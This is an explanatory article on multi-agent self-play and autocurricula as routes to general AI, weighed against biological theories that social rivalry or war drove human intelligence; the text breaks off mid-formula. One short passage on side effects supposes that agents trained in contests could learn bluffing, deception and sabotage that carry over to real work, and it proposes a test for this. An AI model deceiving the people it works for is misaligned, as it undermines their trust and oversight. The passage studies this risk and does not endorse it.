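# Competition, cooperation and war as training environments for general intelligence

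## Why other agents might train general intelligence

Multi-agent training methods place several machine-learning systems in one environment, so that each system's behaviour is part of the problem the others face. Researchers have used these methods since the early 1990s, mostly to build strong game players. Some also hope that competition and cooperation between learning systems could produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to do well on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. The idea draws on a family of theories in biology that traces human intelligence to the difficulty of living among other clever humans.

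### Learning by playing

A penalty kick illustrates the basic terms. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Here the agents are a kicker, who can shoot left or right, and a goalkeeper, who can dive left or right (left is the same side of the goal for both). The kicker scores when the keeper dives the other way. Each agent has a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, but here each policy is a single number. The kicker's is the probability *p* of shooting left, and the keeper's is the probability *q* of diving left. The reward is the score an agent receives after acting. The kicker gets +1 for a goal and −1 for a save, and the keeper gets the opposite.

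Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a 2018 lecture at MIT, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described it as adding some randomness to the actions, comparing the result with what the agent expected, and, if the result was better, adjusting the policy so that those actions come up more often. Suppose the keeper starts out usually diving left, with *q* = 0.8. The kicker's average reward is −(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = −0.6(2*p* − 1), so shooting right earns more reward and *p* falls. Soon nearly every shot goes right. The keeper concedes goals by diving left, so it learns to dive right more often, until shooting left becomes the better choice. Each agent faces a new problem because the other improved, without a designer setting a new task.

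In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. In the penalty game, a single network would take both roles in turn.

The penalty game is also zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most interactions in life are closer to mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, when fishing boats share a stock of fish, each boat earns more by catching more, but all of them lose if the stock collapses.

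### The autocurriculum hypothesis

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives the fullest statement of the argument. It starts with a solitaire version of the board game Go, in which one player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner that has found it has nothing more to learn. When a second player answers every black stone with a white one, the solitaire puzzle becomes a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

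Leibo and colleagues think much AI research is held back by training agents alone. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many complex environments, a lone learner becomes only as intelligent as its environments require, so people have to keep building harder ones. This work resembles video-game design and is about as laborious. They call the resulting bottleneck the "problem problem". They propose that life avoided it because every species' innovations change the conditions to which other species must adapt. For instance, early photosynthesising organisms filled the air with the oxygen that later organisms came to depend on.

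One agent's progress can give another agent something new to learn. Their account distinguishes a strategy from its implementation. In a penalty kick, shooting left is a strategy. Its implementation is the sequence of elementary movements that the agent also has to learn, such as the run-up, planting the foot and swinging the leg. When the keeper changes strategy, the kicker's best reply changes, and the kicker may then have to learn movements it had no reason to practise before. Learning them can free the kicker from a mediocre habit it would otherwise have kept for good.

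Leibo and colleagues call any such shift in the relative value of policies a challenge. Some challenges are beneficial. For example, an animal that drifts to an empty island can use foraging methods that competitors had made worthless on the mainland. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another, with no designer setting them. A reinforcement learner normally has to spend part of its effort on actions that look inferior, in case one of them turns out better. In an autocurriculum, it can find new behaviour just by pursuing the highest reward, because the behaviour that brings the highest reward keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

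A single animal can adapt to challenges, and so can a colony or a whole society. Exogenous challenges come from outside, usually from rivals of the same kind, and a series of them creates an arms race. Endogenous challenges come from inside, when the parts of a group stop working together or start to compete. Examples include cancer in a body and overfishing in a fishing village.

Conflicts of interest within a group can also produce a curriculum of new problems. For example, a fishing village can agree to punish boats that catch too much. But punishing people is a burden that every villager would rather leave to the neighbours, so the rule creates a second dilemma about who enforces it. If the village appoints wardens, somebody has to watch them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one social dilemma always creates another, but they leave a formal proof to future work.

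Competition between groups can reward cooperation within them. Insect colonies that hold together, for example, tend to beat colonies that don't. War as a training environment would therefore also train agents to work with others on their own side.

None of this guarantees progress. Populations that play rock-paper-scissors tend to learn and unlearn the same three strategies repeatedly. The two policies in the penalty game can likewise cycle around the point where *p* and *q* both equal one half. If they settle there, the formula above gives zero whatever either agent does alone. Such a point is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own, so an agent that has reached one has no reason to learn more.

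Leibo and colleagues suggest that whether challenges get harder or repeat depends partly on the size of the game. They expect play to approach an equilibrium when there are few possible strategies, whereas in chess or Go self-play does seem to keep producing new ideas. Challenges also repeat if agents forget how to beat their predecessors, because old strategies then start working again. Designers guard against this by having the current policy play against a large and varied set of older ones. Some forgetting is harmless. For example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, rediscovered several patterns that human experts use and later dropped some of them for new variations.

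Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula alone would generate enough variety to solve the problem problem. They add a condition from human history. Autocurricula presumably occur throughout the animal kingdom, yet other apes did not build up a technology. On this view, humans also have an exceptionally long cultural memory, and two feedback loops may have made use of it. In one, a growing population competes for scarce resources, somebody invents a way to cope, others copy it, and the population grows again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill when a single master craftsman dies. In the other, groups punish their violent members, which over generations leaves more tolerant people, who communicate better and so enforce their rules better. Nobody had built either loop in software, and Leibo and colleagues list doing so as an open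 question.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin, Leibo and colleagues (2024) narrowed the claim further in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They argue that in a two-player zero-sum game, the range of policies worth playing shrinks as skill rises, until only a few remain, which beat one another in a cycle. The agents then stop having new experiences. They therefore expect arms races alone to be of limited use, and look for conditions closer to human society, with crowding, lasting relationships, imitation, and language and institutions that organise people at several scales. They concede that existing multi-agent algorithms still fail at what they call compounding innovation, in which each invention makes the next one possible.

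### OpenAI's bolder version

Two years before the DeepMind paper, OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) made a similar case with far fewer conditions. It described environments in which agents compete for resources as stepping stones to artificial general intelligence (AGI), for two reasons. First, such environments have a "natural curriculum", because the skill of the competitors sets the difficulty, and copies of the agent match its level exactly. Second, they never settle into a stable equilibrium, so even a very capable agent still has a reason to improve.

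The accompanying demonstrations were modest. In one, four red agents chased two green ones across a small simulated field. The red agents learned to gang up on a single target, and the green ones learned to split up so that one could head for the water while the other fled.

Sutskever made stronger claims in a private email, titled "Self play as a key path to AGI", which he sent to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, on 12 June 2017. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk. He called self-play "magical" because agents always face exactly the right level of challenge, however clever they are. A group of children find one another's company challenging, he wrote, and so would a group of superintelligences. He argued that the only way to do well is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". He also said self-play gets something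 out of nothing, because a competitive game with simple rules can have an immensely complicated best strategy.

A month later he estimated in an email that, in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would find that algorithm after another two to four years of work in a "competitive multiagent simulation", which comes to between 2023 and 2025. In the same email he listed the ideas still missing, including how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another.

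The 2018 lecture is the best source for Sutskever's reasoning. Anyone building an intelligent system must decide what task to train it on, and self-play makes that choice much easier because the agents make the environment difficult for one another. An agent needs to win some games and lose others to learn, and an equal opponent provides both. Self-play also turns computing power into data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had gone from random play to beating the world champion in the one-against-one version in about five months, and Sutskever expected processors to keep getting faster and cheaper.

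He then speculated that this could lead to a "society of agents" with language, negotiation, trade, politics and courts. He said that if general intelligence could emerge in such a society, and if the Dota program's rapid improvement carried over to it, the agents' competence should also rise very quickly. When a listener asked about cooperative games, he said that cooperation would be the winning strategy in a sufficiently open-ended game, so it would appear "whether we like it or not".

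By November 2025, Sutskever saw a much narrower role for self-play. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why there were no public proposals for making it work with large language models. Sutskever said that self-play had interested him because it could create models using computing power alone, without data. But he called its older form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow", good for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. He thought self-play was being used in related adversarial set-ups, such as debates between models, or one model looking for mistakes in another's work. He also thought competition could make agents more varied, since an agent that sees its rivals all trying one approach has a reason to try something else.

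Patel's premise was already somewhat out of date. Two months earlier, *SPELL* (2025), a paper on training language models to handle long texts, had described self-play language models as an active line of research, including systems in which one model writes questions and then answers them. Sutskever gave up the claim that the skills were broad, but he did not withdraw his points about matched opponents and data. Others still hold the broad view. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that transformative intelligence will keep emerging from social organisation.

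### Four claims

The argument depends on four separate claims, and people who find good evidence for one easily come to believe the other three without evidence for them.

*Matched difficulty* is the claim that opponents give an agent problems it can learn from at its current level. There is good reason to expect this. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that an untrained agent playing a grandmaster never wins, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Against another beginner, it wins about half the time. But an even score is weak evidence of learning, since two agents that have learned nothing also split their games. Better evidence would be that agents trained against each other improve steadily when tested against humans or a fixed set of opponents not used in training, while agents trained only against fixed opponents stop improving.

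The claim would be weaker if designers had to supply hand-made lessons, or if agents disrupted each other's training. OpenAI ran into the second problem in its 2017 work. In a task where a speaker had to tell a listener where to go, the listener often learned to ignore inconsistent messages, which left the speaker with no feedback to improve from.

*No ceiling* means that the supply of problems never runs out. The natural test is to play the newest version of an agent against every earlier one. If it beats them all, and more training keeps producing versions that beat all their predecessors, the supply has not yet run out. If it loses to an earlier version, training has gone in a circle. A plateau is harder to interpret, because there may be nothing more to learn from the game or the network may be too small to learn it, and the only way to find out which is to train a larger network. OpenAI's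 "no stable equilibrium" cannot be literally true of every competitive game, because any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium. The hope has to be that no agent gets near equilibrium in rich enough games, or that the game itself keeps changing.

*Transfer* is better performance on tasks that were not part of training. Beating an unfamiliar opponent at the same game is weak evidence of transfer, and doing well at a different game is stronger evidence, but the argument ultimately requires agents to do useful work outside games. In each case, the comparison should be with an agent that received the same amount of a different kind of training. An agent that needs some retraining still shows transfer if it learns the new task faster than an untrained agent. In 2018, Sutskever said the biggest open question was how to get agents that develop in self-play to solve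 tasks that people specify. He compared self-play to school, which helps somewhat at work but leaves plenty to learn.

Winning the training game doesn't show that an agent has learned general skills. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions led to reward, and a trick that works only in this game earns the same reward as a general skill. In the penalty-kick game, a kicker can choose left or right by flipping a coin, and no keeper can hold its average reward below zero. Real games demand far more, but finding out how much of what they demand is useful elsewhere requires testing the agent on other tasks. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reports a similar problem even within a game. Some of its simulated athletes learned policies so closely fitted to particular opponents that they failed against new ones, until the researchers varied the opponents used in training.

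*Acceptable side effects* is the claim that people could live with whatever else the agents learn. A contest rewards bluffing as much as good planning if both win. Evidence that deceptive or ruthless habits stay inside the game, or that later training easily removes them, would support the claim. Finding those habits in an agent doing ordinary work for someone who trusts it would count against it. The claim is hard to reconcile with transfer, because the argument needs planning and persuasion to carry over from the game without bluffing and sabotage, and nothing in self-play separates the two. Good behavior during the contest is therefore weak evidence. A better test gives the agent an unfamiliar task where lying would help it succeed, with no instruction against lying, and records what it does.

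## Human evolution: rivalry, cooperation and war as causes of intelligence

Sutskever and others who expect competing machines to acquire general intelligence appeal to human evolution because humans are the only species known to have it. Over the last few million years, the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in volume. A modern brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a bigger one must have brought large benefits. Some biologists think that better brains mainly helped people find food, while others think they helped people deal with one another, as rivals, partners, teachers or enemies. Only the social explanations support the argument for multi-agent training, and they support different versions of it.

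### Clever companions

Nicholas Humphrey, a Cambridge psychologist, was puzzled that apes in laboratories solve reasoning problems that nobody had seen them face in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying, neither of which takes much reasoning.

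In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) proposed that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another. Each member of a group benefits if the group holds together, but can also gain by outmanoeuvring the others. To do both, an animal has to predict how the others will respond to each possible action and plan its replies, as a chess player does. Humphrey gave the example of Robinson Crusoe, who faced plenty of practical problems on his island, but whose life there, in Humphrey's view, became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived.

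If clever animals outwit their companions and leave more offspring, the next generation has cleverer companions to deal with. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet", and it is close to Sutskever's later claim that self-play always supplies an opponent of the right level. Unlike Sutskever, Humphrey expected the process to stop, because social manoeuvring takes time away from finding food. An animal that socialises all morning has to be twice as productive in the afternoon. He noted that the chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, became much less sociable in a year of poor harvest. Simulated agents don't have to feed themselves, so this limit may not apply to them.

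Humphrey also thought that people use their social intelligence on other problems, though not always well. They try to bargain with the weather through prayer. A gambler who has lost repeatedly on red keeps betting on red, as if the wheel would eventually give in. But Humphrey suspected that the same habit helped people invent farming, because a gardener adjusts to how a plant grows and the plant's growth depends on how the gardener treats it. He had no test of this idea, although the argument for multi-agent training depends on this kind of transfer.

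Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, psychologists at the University of St Andrews, put more emphasis on deceit in *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a collection they edited in 1988. In one observation, a young baboon watched an adult female dig up a root, then screamed as though she had attacked him. His mother chased her away and he ate the root. A single case can't show whether the baboon understood what his mother would believe, or whether screaming had simply brought him food before. Comparisons between species are more informative. Byrne and Nadia Corp reported in 2004 that deception is more frequent in primates with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and planning. They found no significant relationship between deception and group size.

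### Brain size, group size and diet

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar gave the social account its best-known measurement. In 1992 he compared the average group size of different primates, *N*, with their neocortex ratio, *C*, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The line that fitted best was

log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ *C*.

Doubling the ratio therefore goes with groups about ten times as large. The ratio accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in group size. Humans have a ratio of about 4.1, so the equation predicts a group of 148 people. That figure is an extrapolation, because no other primate has a ratio that high.

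Dunbar's *social brain hypothesis* is that primates evolved large brains to keep track of many relationships. Primate species with larger brains do tend to live in larger groups, but the same correlation would appear if they had evolved large brains for some other reason and could then manage larger groups. Related species also resemble one another because they share ancestors. If one ancestral monkey species had large brains and lived in large groups, its twenty descendant species don't provide twenty separate pieces of evidence.

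Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species, correcting for shared ancestry and body size. They found that diet predicted brain size, while several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. This could mean that fruit is harder to find, because it ripens in different places at different times and a forager has to remember where. It could also mean that fruit provides more energy, in which case diet explains how primates could sustain large brains but not what they used them for.

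Later studies found a role for both diet and social life. *Why big brains?* compared primates and carnivores. Diet appeared in every best-fitting model of primate brain size, but whole-brain volume was also linked to two measures of sociality. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) also found effects of both, using methods that estimate the effects of ancestry and adaptation together.

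Part of the disagreement seems to come from which measure of the brain researchers use. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses. Social life and cooperation correlated with the absolute volume of the brain and the size of the neocortex. Diet correlated with brain size relative to body size, a measure close to the one DeCasien and colleagues had tested. Dunbar is defending his own hypothesis, but the pattern would explain why competent researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions.

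The results are more mixed when the brain is separated into regions. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) tested 11 features of primates' social and physical surroundings. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, had a clear effect on the whole brain and on both regions studied. Population density, a rough measure of social difficulty, affected the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, about as much as travel did. Its effect was much weaker on the whole brain and not statistically significant in the other region. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) more firmly supports a social explanation. In monkeys and apes, brains grew after bodies did, but then kept growing past the size expected for the body. The paper attributes the excess to social thinking, partly because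 other studies locate the main changes in brain regions used for it.

Even a perfect correlation with group size would leave the autocurriculum hypothesis in some doubt, because larger groups contain more allies and more animals worth copying as well as more potential rivals.

### Companions as teachers

According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, an early talent for learning from other people sets humans apart. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orang-utans and children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden object, and others the social world, such as learning a solution by watching someone. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the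 children did much better on the social ones.

Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. They argued that children start with better social skills and use them to learn what others in their culture already know, and that the wider gap between adult humans and apes develops later. If so, other people contributed to general intelligence mostly by passing on knowledge, and a rival who sets hard problems but keeps the solutions secret would contribute much less.

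One weakness of the test is that the experimenters were human, which may have helped the children in the social tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of apes, although the monkeys have much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either brain size matters less than most of these theories assume, or the tests don't measure whatever apes do better.

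A comparison of two orang-utan species comes closer to testing transfer. In the wild, Sumatran orang-utans are sociable and Bornean ones are more solitary. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested both in zoos, where their living conditions were much the same. The Sumatran animals solved problems better and explored more cautiously. The researchers suggest that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves better learning in general, which also helps an animal working alone. But the study compared only two species, so any other difference in their histories could be responsible.

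*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models a similar idea mathematically. In the model, larger brains are an advantage because they store and manage more information, whether an animal worked it out alone or learned it from others. Larger groups then become useful because they contain more knowledge to copy. Leibo and colleagues' condition about cultural memory fits this work better than it fits the theories about rivalry.

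### Other groups as the main danger

Richard Alexander, a biologist at the University of Michigan, thought the decisive pressure came from other groups of humans. In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) argued that group living has disadvantages because members compete for the same food and mates. These disadvantages are greater in large groups, so large groups must offer some benefit that outweighs them. Alexander rejected cooperative hunting as the explanation because wolves, lions and other animals that hunt together live in small groups, and better weapons should have reduced the number of hunters humans needed. Animals that cooperate to fight off predators also tend to live in small groups. Alexander considered other humans the only adequate threat. When one band finds allies, its neighbours need allies too, and this balance-of-power race can produce groups of any size.

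Humans had become, in Alexander's words, their own principal "hostile force of nature". He also explained why the race between them would not end. Rival human groups belong to the same species, interbreed and borrow one another's culture, so no group gets more than about one step ahead. Unlike a lion, which can't copy a gazelle's tricks, a defeated village can copy its neighbour's spears. In the terms of the autocurriculum hypothesis, this is an argument for both matched difficulty and no ceiling.

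On this account, war trains social skills as well as fighting. People who need a large group for protection have to live among many others whose interests differ from theirs, so they need to maintain a good reputation, spot cheats and hold alliances together. Alexander thought that most of the competition within human groups followed from competition between groups.

Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, turned the argument into predictions about fossils. They call a species ecologically dominant when its own members affect its evolution more than climate, predators and food shortages do. Having no predators isn't enough, because an animal such as an eagle may still starve. Once human ancestors reached this point, success depended on being cleverer than other people, so the pressure would not ease at any fixed level of cleverness.

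Most arms races are limited by something outside the competition. Male guppies with larger, brighter tails, for example, attract more mates but also attract predators. Flinn and colleagues argue that competition between human coalitions avoided this kind of limit because better-organised groups were also better at getting food and staying safe. They see no inherent limit on how complicated human social life could become.

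If they are right, signs of ecological dominance should appear before brain growth or alongside it, and intelligence should have increased most in rich, crowded places. Theories based on hunting predict that it increased when hunting changed, while those based on climate predict that it increased most where conditions were harshest. Flinn and colleagues point out that human ancestors walked upright at least two million years before their brains grew much, and made tools more than half a million years before, so neither change is likely to have caused the growth directly. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, had smaller jaws, ate more meat and spread as far as Georgia and Java. Its brain measured between 600 and 1,057 cubic centimetres, compared with 343 to 560 for the earlier australopithecines. Brain size did not increase sharply with later advances such as spears,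 and brains were no larger in difficult climates.

The same fossils also fit a food theory, since they show brains growing as diets improved. Flinn and colleagues admit that the archaeological evidence is loose and that they can't rule out hunting as an explanation for some human mental abilities. They also treat the disappearance of every other human-like species as a sign of competition, but our ancestors could have eliminated their relatives by eating the same food. Very little in the fossil record shows whether rivalry took place between groups or inside them, so everything they report about fossils could be true even if war had little to do with the evolution of human intelligence.

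Their own chronology also raises a problem for the idea of a race without a limit. Brain size stopped rising about 50,000 years ago, although people kept competing. Perhaps the brain's energy needs or the difficulty of childbirth set a limit after all. Tools and art then changed faster than ever, so if the race continued, it was mostly in culture.

### How war could favour cooperation

Darwin suggested that tribes with many brave and loyal members would defeat tribes with few. But brave members are more likely to be killed, so within each tribe the cowards should leave more children. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), the economist Samuel Bowles calculated how much war it would take for bravery to spread anyway.

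In his model, each group has a probability *k* per generation of fighting another group. The loser disappears, and the winner doubles in size and splits into two. An altruist pays a cost *c*, measured as a reduction in its expected number of offspring, and makes its group more likely to win. Let *s* be the rate at which the chance of winning rises with the proportion of altruists in the group, and *n* the number of people in the group. Finally, *F* is the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups. If *F* is zero, every group has the same mixture of altruists and others, and war has nothing to select. Putting Bowles's equations together, altruism spreads when

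*c* < 2*ks* [*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*].

The term 2*ks* is the effect of altruists on the group's expected growth. The first term in the brackets reflects how concentrated altruists are in the same groups, and 1/*n* is the altruist's own small share of the benefit.

To estimate how often people died in war, Bowles examined 34 archaeological and ethnographic sources and excluded those he considered unreliable or unrepresentative, which left 15 sets of archaeological evidence and eight hunter-gatherer societies. War, which he defined to include ambushes and revenge killings by groups, accounted for about 14% of adult deaths on average. The share varied widely, from 46% at one burial site in Nubia to 3% at another nearby and zero at Gobero in Niger.

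In the model, half of all groups that fight lose and die, so 14% mortality means *k* = 0.28. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *s* = 0.5, *n* = 30 and *F* = 0.08. Altruism can then spread if it reduces an altruist's expected offspring by less than 0.28 × (0.087 + 0.033), or about 3.4%. This is a substantial sacrifice, since without war a trait that reduced expected offspring by 3% would fall from 90% of the population to 10% in about 145 generations. Bowles plots the combinations of mortality and fighting advantage that would let such a trait spread, and concludes that ancestral warfare was probably deadly enough.

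The result is sensitive to *F*. If *F* were 0.02 instead of 0.08, the tolerable cost in the example would fall by more than half. Bowles drew on genetic data from living foragers, and Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* described members of many such groups as slightly less closely related than cousins. Nobody knows whether members of Stone Age groups were as closely related.

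Collins, in *Conflict and social evolution*, objects to the assumption that losing groups vanish. He asks whether any society ever killed all of its rivals' women. If the victors took the women in, the losers' genes would survive, *F* would fall, and selection through war would be weaker. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* describes a model by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman that doesn't require extermination. In it, bravery spreads because victory brings land or mates to the fighter's group, which includes some of his relatives.

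The main limitation of Bowles's model for explaining intelligence is that the individuals in it don't need to think. An altruist is an individual that carries one version of a gene and is worse off for it. The model shows how war could have made people more willing to cooperate, but explaining intelligence requires a further step. The obvious candidate is Alexander's claim that cooperation in large groups is mentally demanding, which Bowles doesn't test.

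War may also have favored traits in people that a machine's designers would not want. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) describes an earlier model by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles in which individuals can be altruistic, parochial or both. Altruists contribute to their own group at a personal cost, and parochial individuals avoid peaceful dealings with outsiders and provoke fights with them. The two traits can evolve together, because parochial individuals start wars and wars reward altruism. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* calls the evidence mixed on whether real people who are generous to their own side are also more hostile to outsiders.

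Alexander also expected animals to exaggerate only a little to partners who share their interests, and to deceive competitors as far as the competitors' gullibility allows. On this view, an agent's loyalty to its teammates would be poor evidence of how it will treat anyone else.

### How common was early war?

One side of the debate over war in human evolution treats war as an ancient force of selection, and the other regards it as a recent development. The dispute is old and often bitter, partly because people think it has implications for modern human nature. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki calls the role of warfare in human evolution one of the most contentious topics in the field.

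Those who think war is ancient often start with chimpanzees, which raid and kill members of neighbouring groups. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* accepts that these attacks happen but points out that the argument also assumes chimpanzees are a good guide to the ancestor they share with humans, and recent foragers a good guide to people who lived tens of thousands of years ago. Nobody has reported comparable killings among bonobos, which are equally close relatives of humans, and the evidence that recent foragers are warlike is disputed.

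Graves provide more direct evidence, but there are few of them. Foragers rarely built fortifications, and they killed one another with the same weapons they used for hunting, so their wars left little to find apart from damaged skeletons. A single discovery can change opinion. *Intergroup conflict*, a review of fighting between groups in many species, describes how amateur archaeologists in the Dutch town of Wassenaar found the remains of 12 people who had died violently and were buried together about 3,400 years ago. Until then, most specialists had thought the Bronze Age was peaceful.

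Bowles's data and Wassenaar are both far too recent to settle the question about intelligence. The oldest site in Bowles's table dates from about 16,000 years ago, more than 30,000 years after average human brain size stopped increasing. There is almost no direct evidence of how often people fought while it was still increasing.

Bowles's average is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's stronger statements. If war caused 14% of adult deaths, it was hardly the main cause of death. Alexander could reply that deaths affect evolution only when some kinds of people are more likely to die than others. A disease that kills clever and slow people at the same rate doesn't select for intelligence, but a raid might. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on how much intelligence improved a person's chance of surviving a raid, which none of these studies measured.

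### Dividing the credit

In 2018, the biologists Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to compare the causes directly. They modelled a person who divides energy between growing a brain, growing a body and having children. A bigger brain brings more skill, which brings in more energy. The person uses that skill on four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing nature with partners, competing with another individual, and competing as a group against another group. González-Forero and Gardner then looked for the mixture of challenges that produced brains and bodies of human size.

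The best match was a mixture of 60% facing nature alone, 30% facing nature with partners and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed almost nothing. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because people could rely on their partners' skills instead of developing their own. These results are the strongest evidence against the war account, and they give little support to Humphrey's. The percentages describe the mixture that worked best in one model, so they don't show that war caused a tenth of human brain growth.

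A newer version of the model, in González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human and human-like species without any direct selection for larger brains. In the model, natural selection favours having more developing egg cells late in a woman's growth, and the same genetic changes enlarge the brain as a side effect. This link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. Flinn and colleagues, by contrast, predicted that intelligence would grow most where the environment was generous. Better fossil and climate records could help to settle this disagreement.

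Researchers can't rerun human evolution without war. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) argue that they should instead write each hypothesis as a model, calculate how brains and bodies would have changed under it, and compare the results with fossils. This improves on verbal arguments, which can be made to fit almost any fossil skull. But a good fit shows only that a cause could have produced the human brain, and a model can be compared only with rival models that have already been built. The method also explains brain size rather than intelligence, which is harder to measure from fossils.

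### Whether social pressure is enough

Even if rivalry helped to make humans intelligent, other animals give good reasons to doubt that rivalry is enough. Wolves live in complicated groups, and Humphrey listed them as an awkward case for his theory. Chimpanzees, baboons and banded mongooses all fight rival groups of their own species. *The dynamics of social cohesion in response to simulated intergroup conflict* examines this fighting in banded mongooses. None of these animals has developed anything like human general intelligence, although their opponents were as well matched to them as humans were to each other.

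Flinn and colleagues can answer that these species never became ecologically dominant, and that few of them form alliances as changeable as human ones. But this answer implies that rivalry alone is not enough, and on their account the rivals also needed tools, a reliable supply of food and the ability to form coalitions of coalitions. Tooby and Cosmides (1988), in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, add that far fewer species fight in coalitions than live in conditions that would reward it. They suspect that the mental abilities required are hard to evolve. If they are right, some of the intelligence that war is supposed to explain had to exist before war could start, though the example of the mongooses suggests that simple group fighting doesn't require much.

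Clever solitary animals raise doubts about whether social life is necessary for intelligence. Octopuses mostly live alone, die within a few years and never learn from their parents. Yet captive ones learn to open jars, and some wild ones carry coconut shells to hide in. Orang-utans, the other awkward case on Humphrey's list, are intelligent without living in complicated societies. Among carnivores, bears and the weasel family are largely solitary but have relatively large brains. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no support for the social brain hypothesis in overall brain size, although more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex.

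An octopus has to catch prey that flees and escape predators that search for it, so its abilities may still have evolved partly in response to other animals. That would support a broad theory in which any adversary can drive the evolution of intelligence, and count against the narrower one in which intelligence needs a society. Octopuses can open jars, but they fall far short of general intelligence.

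Human evolution also differs from self-play in that natural selection enlarged and rewired the brain over thousands of generations, and each child spent years learning from adults. Self-play usually adjusts the connections inside a network whose size and design researchers have already fixed, and its agents typically learn only from one another. If humans owe their general intelligence to a changing brain and an inherited culture as well as to rivals, a simulation that supplies only rivals leaves out much of what produced that intelligence.

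## Hide-and-seek, wrestling and football: skills learned from simple contests

In a simulation, unlike in human evolution, researchers can add or remove rivals as often as they like. In the late 2010s, OpenAI put simulated bodies into simple physical contests and rewarded them for little except winning. The agents learned to duck, feint, build forts and climb over walls. These experiments remain unusually clear examples of an autocurriculum. The researchers also tested whether the skills were useful outside the contests.

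### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built four one-on-one contests. In the first, two agents start face to face and race to opposite ends of an arena. In the second, a blocker tries to stop a runner from getting past. The third is sumo wrestling, in which an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring, and the fourth is a penalty shoot-out. The agents had either a four-legged "ant" body or a humanoid one with 17 motorised joints. The winner usually gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. Both wrestlers also lost 1,000 points for a draw, so they had a reason to attack.

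An untrained humanoid can't stand, which makes winning hard to learn. Two equally clumsy wrestlers might still each win about half their matches. But in the shoot-out, a kicker that can't walk never reaches the ball, so even an untrained goalkeeper wins nearly every time, and the kicker gets no reward to learn from.

To get the agents started, Bansal and colleagues also rewarded basic movement at every step, then faded this reward out. At each step an agent received

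*αs* + (1 − *α*)*R*,

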